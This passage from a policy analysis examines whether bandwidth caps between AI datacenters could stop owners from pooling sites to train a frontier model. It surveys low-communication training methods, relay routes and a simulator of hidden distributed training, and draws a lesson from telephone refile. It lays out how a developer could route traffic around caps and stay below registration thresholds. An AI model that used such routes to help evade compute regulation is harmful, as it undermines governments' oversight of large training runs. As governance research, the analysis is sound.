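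The owner can reduce the total bandwidth at each site by adding up the gradients at places outside the training run. If six network buildings each handle one-sixth of the gradient, each of the 23 sites sends a different sixth to each building and receives that sixth of the sum back. This takes 138 links at 1 Pbit/s and cuts the total at each site from 11.5 to 6 Pbit/s (own arithmetic). The buildings may not need AI chips because, as Epoch AI points out, some network devices can add up gradients themselves. A cap on links between AI sites would then not cover these connections.

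No arrangement can bring the total below that for the same gradient and transfer time. Zhao and Krishnamurthy prove that any cut separating some training sites from the others must carry at least *S*, even if the network contains switches or other intermediate points. The links around a single site are one such cut. A site can send less only if the gradient is made smaller, for instance by compression, or if the sites synchronize less often.

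Zhao, Pal and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Direct-Connect Topologies for Collective Communications*, reach a matching result for sites that do their own adding. When all sites have equal bandwidth, the shortest possible transfer time depends on the number of sites and each site's total bandwidth, not on how many links share that total. For Epoch AI's 23 sites, each site's total stays between 6 and 12 Pbit/s in each direction whether the owner builds a ring, a mesh or a set of central servers. The bandwidth between any two sites can range from zero to 5.7 Pbit/s, so a limit on bandwidth between pairs mainly determines which network the owner will build.

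## At which cap levels relaying makes a difference

Relaying makes a difference only if a pair cap is below the rate two sites need for pooling, but not so far below that relays can't make up the shortfall. If the cap is above that rate, the sites can use their direct link. Whether a proposed cap falls in the range where relaying matters depends on the size of the model, the number of places that can relay traffic and, above all, how often the owner's training method requires the sites to exchange data.

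### Three ranges for a pair cap

In Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design, the gradient is 1.15 Pbit and each training step takes about 5 seconds. Two sites that exchange gradients at every step, and keep computing during the transfer, need 230 Tbit/s in each direction to train at full speed. At 115 Tbit/s, each exchange takes as long as two steps, so together the sites process no more data than one could alone (own arithmetic).

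These two sites therefore gain something from pooling over their direct link alone under any cap above 115 Tbit/s. With nine relays, they can exchange data at ten times the cap, so they gain from pooling under any cap above 11.5 Tbit/s. Between 11.5 and 115 Tbit/s, they gain only if they use relays, and below 11.5 Tbit/s, nine relays are not enough. The rule-maker can calculate the upper boundary from the model and the training method. The lower boundary also depends on how many relays the owner builds, and with 50 it drops to about 2.3 Tbit/s (own arithmetic).

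If the other sites join the training instead of only relaying, the middle range is wider. In a full mesh of 23 sites, each link carries 2/23 of the gradient in each direction, so the group can train at full speed under a cap of 20 Tbit/s. The group's output doesn't fall to that of a single site until the cap is down to 0.87 Tbit/s. With *N* sites, this lower boundary is 4/*N*² of the same boundary for two sites alone (own arithmetic). Running 23 sites for the output of one would not be worthwhile, but under a cap between 1 and 20 Tbit/s the group would be slowed and still produce more than a single site.

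The effect of a cap is gradual in simulations too. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) simulated training a much smaller model, with 5 billion parameters, on eight datacenters that exchanged gradients every second. The chips spent half their time computing with 85 Gbit/s of bandwidth, and 95% with 198 Gbit/s.

### Training with rare exchanges

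All these boundaries are much lower if the sites exchange data less often. *DiLoCo* (2023) introduced the best-known method of low-communication training, whose name is short for Distributed Low-Communication. All sites start from the same parameters, and each trains separately on its own data for *H* steps. Each site then subtracts its new parameters from the common starting point, and the sites average the differences:

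Δ = (1/*M*) × Σ (θ<sub>start</sub> − θ<sub>*m*</sub>)

Here *M* is the number of sites, and θ<sub>*m*</sub> denotes the parameters at site *m* after its *H* steps. A second algorithm uses Δ as a gradient to update the common parameters, carrying over part of the earlier updates as momentum. Every site then starts the next round from the updated parameters.

Δ contains as many numbers as an ordinary gradient, but the sites send it only once every *H* steps. The paper's default *H* is 500, which cuts average traffic by a factor of 500. *OpenDiLoCo* (2024) repeated the experiment with eight workers and a model of 150 million parameters. The model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, was 13.73, compared with 13.68 for conventional training with the same computation and 500 times the traffic.

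The method becomes less efficient with more sites, because their copies of the model drift apart between exchanges. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) uses results from *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) to estimate that going from one site to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the computation. If the loss continued at the same pace, 23 sites would achieve about as much as 12 or 13 working in lockstep (own arithmetic). The loss shrinks as models grow, so this figure may be too pessimistic for a very large model.

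Plain DiLoCo lowers the total traffic but not the peak. When the sites synchronize, they send the whole list at once and stop training until it arrives. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) presents a version that spreads out the transfer by dividing the model into fragments and synchronizing each one at a different step. The sites keep training while a fragment is in transit and apply the result a few steps late. Epoch AI estimates that this version, with 4 bits per entry, reduces traffic by a factor of 100 compared with exchanging full gradients at every step. The reduction is smaller than plain DiLoCo's factor of 500 because the sites synchronize each fragment more often, about every 30 steps.

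The recommended maximum delay is five steps. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) tested that delay without dividing the model into fragments, and two runs with 1.5 billion parameters broke down, one after about 900 steps and the other after about 500. The delay also saved hardly any time on slow links, as would be expected if a transfer takes far longer than five steps. An owner under a tight cap would therefore need the fragments as well as the delay.

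Douillard, Rush and colleagues at Google went further with Decoupled DiLoCo, which doesn't require the sites to keep pace with one another. A central synchronizer collects a fragment from whichever sites are ready within a short window, gives more weight to sites that have processed more data, and sends back the result. If one site fails, the others keep training. The synchronizer runs on ordinary processors, so the owner could put it in a building without AI chips, where a cap on links between AI sites wouldn't cover its links.

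In the simulation with eight datacenters, this method needed 3.3 Gbit/s to keep the chips computing 95% of the time, or 0.84 Gbit/s with 4 bits per entry, instead of 198 Gbit/s. The researchers also trained an actual model with 12 billion parameters. According to Google DeepMind's announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), this run covered four regions of the United States with 2 to 5 Gbit/s between them and was more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronization. The paper itself calls this comparison somewhat contrived, because a serious conventional run would have reserved more bandwidth.

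The quality tests covered models of up to 9 billion parameters. With eight groups of chips, the largest model averaged 68.0% on text benchmarks and 55.3% on image benchmarks, compared with 67.8% and 56.2% for conventional training. There is no sign of a large quality loss at that size, but the model in Epoch AI's design is thousands of times larger.

### Compression, and the largest run so far

The owner can also shrink the list by using fewer bits for each entry. Douillard, Rush and colleagues found that cutting each entry from 16 bits to 4 raised the model's error by only 0.09%. Cutting to 2 bits raised it by 32%, and cutting to 1 bit raised it by 83%, so simple rounding stops working somewhere below 4 bits.

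Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, got past this limit by sending only the most important entries of each update. Each participant divided its update into blocks of 4,096 entries, kept the 64 largest in each block and rounded those to 2 bits. It added most of what it left out to its next update, so that information was delayed rather than lost. The paper reports more than 146-fold compression, which matches a comparison with 32-bit entries. Compared with the 16-bit entries used for the other calculations here, it would be about 73-fold (own arithmetic).

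The model has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. On average, about 17 participants contributed to each round, each with at least eight NVIDIA B200 chips. They trained for 20 minutes, or 30 local steps, and then exchanged updates, which took 70 seconds on average. Each participant uploaded its update to a cloud storage service, and all the others downloaded it from there. No two participants needed a direct link, so a cap on traffic between pairs of them would not have affected the training.

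The finished model performed about as well as Meta's Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model trained on almost twice as many tokens. It scored higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge (67.1% against 65.6%), and lower on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning (80.6% against 84.3%). The two models were trained on different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

Rule-makers should be cautious about the bandwidth figures in this paper. Lidin and colleagues say that each participant stayed within 110 Mbit/s for uploads and 500 Mbit/s for downloads. The paper's compression settings imply that each update is about 16 gigabits, which would take over two minutes to upload at that speed. Downloading 19 others would take about ten minutes (own arithmetic). Either the connections were faster than stated or the updates were smaller than the settings imply. Even at the stated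 speeds, the chips would have been computing for well over half the time.

The downloads take longer than the uploads because each site selects different entries. A relay can't add the shortened lists together into one of the same length, so each site has to download all the others' lists. With 23 sites, each would download only about a third less than if they exchanged full sums with 4 bits per entry (own arithmetic). This kind of compression saves the most when few sites take part.

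### Where the boundaries move for a large site

The table gives the pair cap at which sites could train Epoch AI's model at full speed, if transfers run alongside computation (own arithmetic). It leaves out any loss of quality from exchanging less often.

| Training method | Two sites alone | Two sites with nine relays | Full mesh of 23 training sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange every step, 16 bits per entry | 230 Tbit/s | 23 Tbit/s | 20 Tbit/s |
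| Exchange every 500 steps, 16 bits | 460 Gbit/s | 46 Gbit/s | 40 Gbit/s |
| Exchange every 500 steps, 4 bits | 115 Gbit/s | 12 Gbit/s | 10 Gbit/s |

A pair cap of 1 Tbit/s would be very effective against sites that exchange gradients at every step. Two sites could not usefully pool even with nine relays, and a mesh of 23 would process only about 15% more data than one site alone. If the owner switches to 500 local steps between exchanges, the same cap is more than twice what two sites need, so they can pool over their direct link without the relays that mattered so much at 100 Tbit/s.

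A site cap of 1 Tbit/s might not stop this either. Sending the 1.15 Pbit update would take about 19 minutes, while 500 steps of 5 seconds take about 42 minutes. If the chips sat idle during each transfer, they would still be computing 68% of the time, or 90% if the update were sent at 4 bits per entry. If 23 sites do all the adding themselves, each sends almost twice as much, which takes about 37 minutes and still fits within the 42 minutes (own arithmetic).

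The sites could also keep training during the transfer by dividing the model into 100 fragments and starting to send a new fragment every five steps. At 1 Tbit/s, exchanging a fragment would take about 12 seconds between two sites and about 22 seconds among 23 sites. Both times are within the recommended delay of five steps, or 25 seconds (own arithmetic).

Nobody has shown that such training works at this scale. Covenant-72B was the largest published run based on DiLoCo when Rahman (2026) surveyed the field in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*. Epoch AI's model has 1,000 times as many parameters, and its run would take about 100,000 times as much computation (own arithmetic). Covenant-72B also exchanged updates every 30 steps rather than every 500. If two sites training Epoch AI's model did the same, with 5-second steps and 16 bits per entry, they would need 7.7 Tbit/s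 (own arithmetic). A site cap of 1 Tbit/s would reduce their combined output to about a quarter of what one site could produce alone.

A site cap would have to be extremely low to defeat the method in the table that needs the least bandwidth. For 23 sites that exchange updates every 500 steps at 4 bits per entry, pooling stops being better than using one site alone when the cap falls to about 5 to 10 Gbit/s per site, depending on where the owner adds up the updates. Scher and Thiergart's estimate of text traffic implies that a site with 100,000 chips needs about 0.5 Gbit/s to answer its users (own arithmetic). A cap between these two levels is conceivable for a site that handles only text, but it would leave little room for video, backups or copying a new model to the site.

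### Rahman's simulator

Robi Rahman of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has made the most detailed estimate of how much a bandwidth limit would hinder an evader. He considers a developer that hides from a regulator by dividing its chips among many small facilities, or nodes, rather than a company with a few enormous campuses. Each node has no more computing power than 16 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, because a treaty proposed by Scher and others in 2025 would require anything larger to register. In the main scenario, every node has an ordinary internet connection of 100 Mbit/s with a delay of 100 milliseconds, and the developer has up to about two years for the run.

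The simulator starts from the total number of operations the chips perform for training and multiplies it by an efficiency factor, η. The result is the amount of computation that would do the same job in a single cluster. The factor has up to four parts:

η = η<sub>H</sub> × η<sub>comp</sub> × η<sub>rep</sub> × η<sub>act</sub>

- η<sub>H</sub> is the loss from exchanging updates less often, calculated as 1 − α log<sub>10</sub>(*H*). For a model with 250 billion parameters, α is about 0.05, so 50 local steps waste about 9% of the computation. With 500 steps the loss would be about 13% (own arithmetic).
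- η<sub>comp</sub> is the loss from compression. Rahman sets it at 1% for 150-fold compression, based on Covenant-72B.
- η<sub>rep</sub> is the loss from averaging many separately trained copies. It is usually the largest, leaving between 15% and 90% of the computation.
- η<sub>act</sub> applies only when several nodes hold parts of one copy and have to send intermediate results to one another in compressed form.

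A small node can't hold a large model in memory, so the developer has to train a smaller model on more data than is ideal for its size. A single cluster could get the same quality with less computation. Rahman multiplies the computation by a further penalty to account for this, which gives "quality-adjusted" computation.

He then searches for the cheapest hardware that can perform the equivalent of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the level above which the EU's AI Act sets additional duties. The costs cover hardware only.

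| Connection per node | Nodes | Hardware cost | Quality-adjusted operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Mbit/s | 3,082 | $2.79 billion | 9.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| 30 Mbit/s | 168 | $118.6 million | 6.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| 100 Mbit/s | 34 | $30.7 million | 6.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| 300 Mbit/s | 23 | $18.6 million | 4.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| 1 Gbit/s | 16 | $12.9 million | 5.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> |

Lowering the cap from 1 Gbit/s to 100 Mbit/s slightly more than doubles the cost. Lowering it further to 10 Mbit/s raises the cost by a factor of 91, with most of the increase below 30 Mbit/s, where the cheapest arrangement requires two nodes to share each copy of the model. The most expensive option also produces the best model, which accounts for part of the increase. The cost per quality-adjusted operation rises by a factor of about 61 (own arithmetic). The average home connections in the United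 States and China would both be fast enough to keep the cost below $35 million.

These speeds are for a node's whole connection, so they correspond to a site cap, not a pair cap. Under a pair cap of 10 Mbit/s, a node that exchanges data with ten partners has 100 Mbit/s in total, and the developer needs $30.7 million of hardware instead of $2.79 billion. That arrangement has 34 nodes, so each node has 33 possible partners, more than three times as many as it needs. Limiting each node to 10 Mbit/s in total would require a pair cap of about 0.3 Mbit/s (own arithmetic).

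Rahman calibrated the simulator's main efficiency factors on models of at most 16 billion parameters, trained as at most 16 separate copies. His scenarios extrapolate to models 10 to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many copies. In the table, only the 1 Gbit/s case stays within the tested number of copies, and its 91-billion-parameter model is still far larger than those in the calibration. Rahman considers his general finding robust, but says the exact values are very uncertain above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which he estimates would take $3.8 billion of hardware at 100 Mbit/s. More cautious assumptions about splitting a model among eight nodes lower the quality-adjusted result for 2,000 nodes by 49%.

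Some of Rahman's assumptions favor the developer. He assumes it always has enough fresh training data, can keep the operation secret for up to two years and never has to wait for a slow node. But methods may also improve beyond what he assumes. He originally assumed 16-fold compression and raised this to 150-fold after Covenant-72B.

### Whether bandwidth caps are worth having

Rahman concludes that they are not. He assesses how well possible countermeasures would work against states and other actors, and how much they would burden everyone else.

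| Measure | Against non-state actors | Against states | Burden on others | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth caps | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Traffic monitoring by internet providers | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Registration based on chip memory | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
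| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |

The high rating in the first row applies only if a government could impose the cap, and Rahman thinks it couldn't. Each node contains hardware worth hundreds of thousands of dollars, so a faster connection is a trivial expense. Nodes could be placed among ordinary homes, and there are too many broadband customers to check. The government would therefore have to restrict everyone's internet access to far below current speeds, and developers could respond with more compression and more local steps.

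This argument is convincing for hidden nodes but much weaker for large sites. A regulator would know where they are, since Rahman writes that datacenters of that size consume too much power to hide, and a cap on a few dozen known campuses wouldn't affect household broadband. The extreme burden is the main difference between bandwidth caps and the measures he recommends. He estimates that cutting a node from 100 to 10 Mbit/s raises the developer's costs about 91-fold, whereas registration based on memory raises them by roughly half.

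Other writers doubt that governments can control distributed training at all. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites Mueller's view that AI runs on ordinary distributed computing, so a government would have to control all of that infrastructure to regulate it. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) expect low-communication training to make large runs harder to detect and shut down, but argue that some measures, such as export controls on chips, remain useful.

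Epoch AI expects technical progress to keep bandwidth from limiting training over the internet, and sees collecting enough chips as the real obstacle. As of late 2025, the largest such runs had used about a thousandth of the computation of leading models. This is reassuring about volunteers and small companies, but the owner of several large datacenters already has the chips, so a chip shortage can't substitute for a bandwidth cap.

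With 500 local steps between exchanges, two sites could train Epoch AI's model using less than 1% of the 57.6 Tbit/s that Internet2 sent over a single fiber pair (own arithmetic). They could rent that much capacity on existing cables instead of laying new fiber. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* says that secret datacenters would need huge amounts of fiber between them and that the construction would be easy to notice, which is true of sites that exchange gradients at every step.

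The case for a cap on large sites is therefore that it discourages pooling, even if it can't prevent it. An owner who now trains in lockstep would have to switch to a method that nobody has tried at that scale. If Epoch AI's estimate for smaller models held, a group of 23 sites would also lose almost half its output. Two or three sites would lose much less, and the loss might nearly disappear for the largest models. The cap may be worthwhile for a government that wants to slow the biggest runs, but it can't guarantee on its own that no group of sites exceeds the chip limit.

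Either government would have to base the cap on low-communication training. A cap of 1 Tbit/s may hardly slow training down if the owner uses 500 local steps, even though lockstep training requires hundreds of terabits per second. The government would also need to review the cap regularly, since a single published run led Rahman to raise the assumed compression ninefold.

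## The routes a rule-maker has to consider

Under a pair cap, an owner could relay data between two sites through the public internet, a group of small sites, another company's datacenter or a building where many networks connect. Each route has enough capacity for some kinds of training but not others. A rule about "links between AI datacenters" would miss most of these routes.

### How much a route would have to carry

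Internet exchanges publish some of the clearest figures on how much traffic can pass through one place. An internet exchange is a set of switches through which many networks pass data directly to one another. DE-CIX (2026), which operates more than 60 of them, recorded a peak of 19.6 Tbit/s in Frankfurt on July 7, 2026, during a World Cup match. All its exchanges together reached 29.5 Tbit/s. Each network joins an exchange through one or more ports. In May 2026, DE-CIX reported that it had installed the first 800 Gbit/s customer port at any exchange.

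The table compares these figures with the bandwidth that different kinds of training need (own arithmetic). The last column counts traffic in both directions.

| Training | Rate in each direction | 800 Gbit/s ports per site | Traffic compared with Frankfurt's peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| One link in Epoch AI's ring of 23 sites | 6 Pbit/s | 7,500 | 610 times |
| Two sites, Epoch AI's model, exchange every step | 230 Tbit/s | 288 | 23 times |
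| Two sites, Llama 3.1 405B, exchange every step | 1.05 Tbit/s | 2 | 11% |
| Two sites, Epoch AI's model, exchange every 500 steps | 460 Gbit/s | 1 | 5% |
| The same with 4 bits per entry | 115 Gbit/s | 1 | 1% |
| One Covenant-72B participant, at the stated speeds | 0.11 Gbit/s up, 0.5 Gbit/s down | 1 | 0.003% |

The Frankfurt exchange could not carry the traffic needed to train Epoch AI's model in lockstep across two sites. The Internet Society's *DE-CIX Frankfurt* (2026) gives the combined speed of all 1,002 members' ports there as 86 Tbit/s, while the two sites would need ports totalling 460 Tbit/s. That is almost twice the capacity of all DE-CIX customers worldwide. If the sites exchanged updates only every 500 steps, one fast port each would be enough.

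### Another company's datacenter

Another company whose AI site has links to both A and B can act as the relay. Those links count toward a pair cap, but the cap doesn't stop them from carrying someone else's data. The company would agree only if it had spare capacity or were offered a good price.

Large operators already have networks suitable for relaying traffic around a cap. Mauldin (2026) estimates in *Connecting the AI Revolution* that cloud, content and AI companies used 75% of the world's international capacity in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic are building private networks between their important datacenters, but they still rely on the large cloud companies' networks to reach the rest of the world. Heavy traffic between an AI company's site and another company's datacenter is therefore normal and doesn't show that anyone is evading a cap.

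An owner can also rent a relay from a cloud company, as Skyplane's users do. Skyplane's planner, built by Jain and colleagues, uses lists of the speed and price of sending data between every pair of cloud regions. Measuring the speeds cost about $4,000 in data charges. The user sets a minimum speed or a maximum price, and the planner chooses the routes and the number of machines to rent in each region. Each machine at the source reads the data in small pieces and sends them over up to 64 connections. Machines in the relay region pass the pieces on, and stop accepting new ones when too many are waiting. Machines at the destination write the pieces to storage.

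Cloud companies charge for data that leaves a region but not for data that arrives, so a transfer between two cloud regions incurs a second charge if it goes through a relay. At the 2022 prices that Jain and colleagues used, sending 1 Gbit/s out of Amazon's cloud for an hour cost $40.50, while the machine that sent it cost $1.50. The added cost therefore depends mostly on which relay is used. Sending data from an Amazon region in the western United States to a Microsoft region in Britain cost $0.09 per gigabyte, and a detour through another Amazon region in the United States added only $0.02.

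These prices would make a rented relay very expensive for lockstep training but affordable for low-communication training. The gradient of Epoch AI's model is 144,000 gigabytes. If A and B sent every gradient through a cloud region at $0.09 per gigabyte, the 1.8 million exchanges would cost about $47 billion, roughly half the price of the datacenter buildings. Exchanging only once every 500 steps would cut the cost to about $93 million, and also using 4 bits per entry would cut it to about $23 million (own arithmetic). A customer that large could probably negotiate a discount.

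The Microsoft machines in the Skyplane tests could each send at most 16 Gbit/s. The owner would therefore have to rent about 58 of them to relay 460 Gbit/s in each direction, and almost 29,000 to relay the traffic from lockstep training (own arithmetic).

A pair cap covers the links to a cloud region only if the region counts as an AI site. Many cloud companies have AI chips and ordinary servers in the same region, sometimes in separate buildings, so whether the cap applies could depend on which building receives the data.

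### When a relay makes a transfer faster

Skyplane's best-known results make relays look more useful than they are. Skyplane moved data up to 4.6 times as fast as Amazon's own transfer service and up to 5 times as fast as Google's. But it used up to eight machines in each region, and neither company discloses how many its own service uses.

Jain and colleagues separated the two effects by comparing transfers with and without relays, using the same number of machines. On a route between continents, relays made transfers 2.08 times as fast on average. On a route within one continent, the gain was only 3%.

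Another of their tests shows how much extra machines can matter. One machine sent data directly from a Microsoft region in the eastern United States to an Amazon region in Japan at 1.71 Gbit/s. Four machines with a choice of relays reached 8.07 Gbit/s. If four machines had sent four times as much as one over the direct path, they would have reached 6.8 Gbit/s, so the relays would account for a factor of only about 1.2 (own arithmetic).

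Lai, Chowdhury and Madhyastha (2018), in *To Relay or Not to Relay for Inter-Cloud Transfers?*, were more skeptical of relaying. They rented machines in 40 datacenters belonging to Amazon, Microsoft and Google. They first measured a single connection between two machines, as earlier studies had. By that measure, about 40% of transfers between Amazon regions ran at least 1.5 times as fast through a relay.

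Lai and colleagues traced most of this gain to the way a single connection works. The sender may have only a certain amount of data in transit, called the window, before it has to wait for confirmation that some of it has arrived. The highest possible speed is therefore the window divided by the round-trip time:

speed = window / round-trip time

The largest window in these tests was 7 megabytes, and a round trip between São Paulo and Mumbai took up to 390 milliseconds. At that delay, one connection could carry about 144 Mbit/s. A relay halfway could double the speed by splitting the connection into two shorter ones, but so could a second direct connection (own arithmetic).

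Splitting a connection at relays can still help when the sender uses only one connection. *Pied Piper* (2018) tested one cloud relay near the sender and another near the receiver. This setup was about ten times as fast as sending directly with BBR or PCC, two improved methods for setting a connection's sending rate.

When Lai and colleagues opened many connections at once, the differences between routes almost disappeared. Small Amazon machines in Tokyo, Sydney, São Paulo, Frankfurt and Oregon sent data to the central United States at 413 to 441 Mbit/s. Larger machines in the same places reached 4,740 to 4,834 Mbit/s. On Google's cloud, connections from one machine to several regions shared a total of about 2 Gbit/s. The provider was limiting each machine's total traffic, and a relay can't raise that limit.

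Most of the machines in this study were small, and Lai and colleagues acknowledged that larger ones might benefit more. The Skyplane tests suggest that they do on some long routes, where one large machine can send more than the direct path can carry. The results are consistent because a relay helps when the path between two places is the bottleneck, but not when each sender has already reached its own limit. A relay would therefore help under a pair cap but not under a strict site cap.

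### Exchanges and carriers' networks

A colocation exchange can serve as a relay even without large numbers of servers. It rents space to many networks, and any two of them can ask the building's operator to run a cable between their equipment. Equinix's *Investor Relations* page lists 282 datacenters of this kind in 77 metropolitan areas, with more than 529,000 connections between customers. Converge Digest reports about 507,000 connections at the end of 2025, including 437,700 physical cables. Ramaswamy (2026), in *What 500,000 Interconnections Reveal About the Future of Enterprise Connectivity*, describes the connections as direct and private. Traffic on such cables doesn't pass through the shared switches of an internet exchange like DE-CIX, so it can be far larger than the exchange's peak figures suggest.

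A regulator can't tell how much traffic cables can carry from their number alone, because capacity also depends on the equipment at each end. Four fiber pairs from A to the building and another four from there to B could just carry the 230 Tbit/s needed for lockstep training of Epoch AI's model, if each pair ran at the speed Internet2 achieved on a single pair. At that speed, a 6 Pbit/s link would take about 105 pairs on each side (own arithmetic). Eight pairs would be a modest order for a building with thousands of cables, even though 230 Tbit/s is 23 times the record at Frankfurt's exchange.

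Low-communication training could use the shared switches instead. DE-CIX says its number of 400 Gbit/s ports rose by 120% in 2025, and it has opened an exchange specifically for AI traffic. Techzine's *Dutch internet exchange sets new record* (2026) reports that the number of such ports at the Amsterdam exchange AMS-IX grew by 65% in a year. One 400 Gbit/s port at each site is more than enough for the 115 Gbit/s that two sites need if they exchange updates every 500 steps at 4 bits per entry. DE-CIX counted 48 exabytes of traffic at Frankfurt in 2025, an average of about 12 Tbit/s, so the two sites would add only about 2% (own arithmetic).

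The delay depends on how far the building is from the direct route. *Shortcuts through Colocation Facilities* (2017) measured delays between devices in consumer networks for a month and found that relays in colocation buildings were faster than the direct route in 76% of cases, by anything from a few milliseconds to hundreds. Ten relays in six large buildings were enough for about three-quarters of those improvements. An owner's private fiber between two sites probably follows a much more direct path than consumer traffic does, so a relay would be more likely to add a few milliseconds than to save any.

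The owner has to pay for capacity on both halves of the route and for the connection inside the building. Digging trenches is the largest expense in Epoch AI's network, but nobody needs to dig one if a carrier already has fiber there. The carrier and the building's operator have to cooperate, but connecting customers is their normal business, and they don't need to know what the data is for.

A hub that has no AI chips falls outside a rule about links between AI datacenters, even if it relays hundreds of terabits per second. A carrier's network also falls outside the rule if the carrier sells each site a separate connection to the carrier's equipment and forwards the data between them.

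### The public internet

A and B could also buy ordinary internet service and let the providers choose the route. The research firm TeleGeography estimates that the internet's international connections had a combined capacity of 2,259 Tbps in mid-2026, up 23% in a year and more than double the 2022 total (Brodsky, 2026, *International Internet Bandwidth Now Totals 2,259 Tbps*). That estimate excludes connections within a country and the private networks of large companies. With private networks included, more than 6.4 Pbps of international bandwidth was in use in 2024 (Mauldin, 2025, *International Bandwidth Demand Surpasses 6.4 Pbps*).

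Two sites training Epoch AI's model in lockstep would need about a tenth of the internet's total international capacity. One 6 Pbit/s link in the ring would need more than two and a half times that total, and almost as much bandwidth as all international users together used in 2024 (own arithmetic). In practice, the public internet would fall short at much lower traffic rates, because its capacity is spread over routes around the world and other users need most of it.

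For low-communication training, the limit is each site's own internet connection. Brodsky reports that most demand is now for 100 Gbit/s ports and 400 Gbit/s ports are spreading quickly in Europe and the United States. Two 100 Gbit/s ports at each site would carry the 115 Gbit/s in the table. Covenant-72B's participants trained their much smaller model with far less bandwidth.

Delays vary more on the public internet than on a private line. A site that trains separately for 500 steps can tolerate this as long as the update arrives in time for the next exchange. Only the two sites' internet providers have to cooperate, and their normal service is to deliver data anywhere. Brodsky expects the cost of carrying each unit of data to keep falling as new cables come into use.

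A cap on links between AI datacenters would not cover traffic sent through their network providers, since each site has a link only to its provider. Regulators would also find it hard to extend the cap to such routes, because the same connection carries answers to users, software downloads and backups. A cap on each site's total traffic would not require them to separate these uses.

### Many small sites

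The owner can build relays as well as rent them. Any limit on site size will probably have a threshold below which the regulator doesn't treat a building as an AI site. A relay only has to forward data, so it can contain few or no AI chips and stay below almost any threshold.

If the pair cap ignores buildings below the threshold, one small site with enough fiber can do the same job as an exchange. If the cap covers those small sites too, the owner needs more of them. Under a pair cap of 1 Tbit/s, training Epoch AI's model in lockstep would take 229 relays in addition to the direct link. If the datacenters exchanged data only every 500 steps, four relays would be enough even under a pair cap of 100 Gbit/s (own arithmetic).

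The connection at each small site matters more than the number of chips. Rahman's hidden nodes have ordinary 100 Mbit/s connections, and relaying 460 Gbit/s in each direction would take about 9,200 nodes (own arithmetic). A small building beside a long-distance fiber route would be much more useful. It would add little delay, and its main costs would be switches, power and the fiber to connect it. The owner would need permits and perhaps a carrier's help, but no competitor or cloud company would have to agree.

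There seems to be no published case of anyone using small AI sites mainly as relays. Relaying through an existing exchange would usually be easier, so small sites matter most if a government closes that route. If it extends its cap to exchanges but not to small sites, datacenter owners would have a reason to build small sites as relays.

### Telephone calls through third countries

Telephone companies found a similar way around rules that applied to pairs of countries. According to the OECD's *Refile and Alternate Calling Procedures* (1995), when a call crossed a border, the carrier in the caller's country paid the carrier in the other country to complete it. Each pair of carriers agreed on an "accounting rate" per minute, and the payment was normally half that rate.

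The rates varied widely. In 1993, American carriers paid British Telecom $0.31 per minute but paid $1.03 for calls to Spain. The OECD estimated that a British carrier could send a call on to Spain for less than $0.50. An American carrier that sent its Spanish calls through Britain would save roughly $0.20 to $0.25 per minute. Carriers called this practice refile, and it was profitable whenever the two payments along the detour came to less than the direct one.

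International regulations were meant to remove the advantage of diverting calls. If a carrier used a route the destination country hadn't agreed to, it still owed that country what it would have paid on the agreed route, unless the country accepted a different amount. So the payment depended on where the call began and ended rather than on the path it took. But the OECD pointed out that the destination country first had to identify the diverted calls. The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, was still working on the problem in 2012, when its *Resolution 29* called for studies of refile and of calls whose origin nobody could identify.

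Carriers that tried to block refile directly had trouble too. In the early 1980s, some companies used British Telecom's network to forward telexes from continental Europe to North America. Other European operators complained, and British Telecom banned the practice. The European Commission then ruled that forwarding telexes for others did not violate the international recommendations, so the operators couldn't use them to justify the ban.

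Refile helped end a rule of the US telecommunications regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). The rule required foreign carriers to offer all American carriers the same rate, to apply that rate to calls in both directions, and to send each American carrier return calls in proportion to the calls it had sent. The FCC wanted to stop foreign monopolies from playing American carriers off against one another. FCC (1997) found that most payments to foreign carriers were well above cost, and set maximum rates of $0.15 to $0.23 per minute, depending on the foreign country's income.

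From 2004, the FCC exempted countries whose rates had fallen to these levels. By 2012, it had exempted 165 routes and still applied the older rule to 38, which carried 1.7% of the minutes. Foreign carriers on those 38 routes had little reason to agree to equal rates in both directions, because they could send calls to the United States more cheaply through a third country with an exempt route.

In *International Settlements Policy Reform* (2012), the FCC concluded that the rule had come to make it harder for American carriers to negotiate low rates, the opposite of its intended effect. The FCC abolished the rule on every route except the one to Cuba. The United States and Cuba had no direct telephone service at the time, so all calls between them already went through other countries. For Cuba, the FCC kept the maximum rates and the requirement to treat American carriers equally, but dropped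 the other two conditions because they would have given Cuban carriers a reason to keep routing calls through other countries.

A bandwidth cap could fail in the same way if it left some routes unregulated, since traffic would move to them. However, refile avoided high prices rather than a limit on volume, and the OECD and the FCC both wanted those prices to fall. The OECD even recommended that regulators encourage refile to lower them, and the FCC also cited growing competition as a reason to abolish its rule. Neither document measures how many calls were rerouted.

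A government that limits bandwidth would want to stop the detours instead. It could apply the principle of the telephone regulations and count data by origin and final destination, regardless of route. It would then face the difficulty the OECD described, because a relay can receive data addressed to itself and send it on under a new address. A site cap avoids that problem, since the regulator doesn't need to know where the data is going.

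## Choosing what the cap should count

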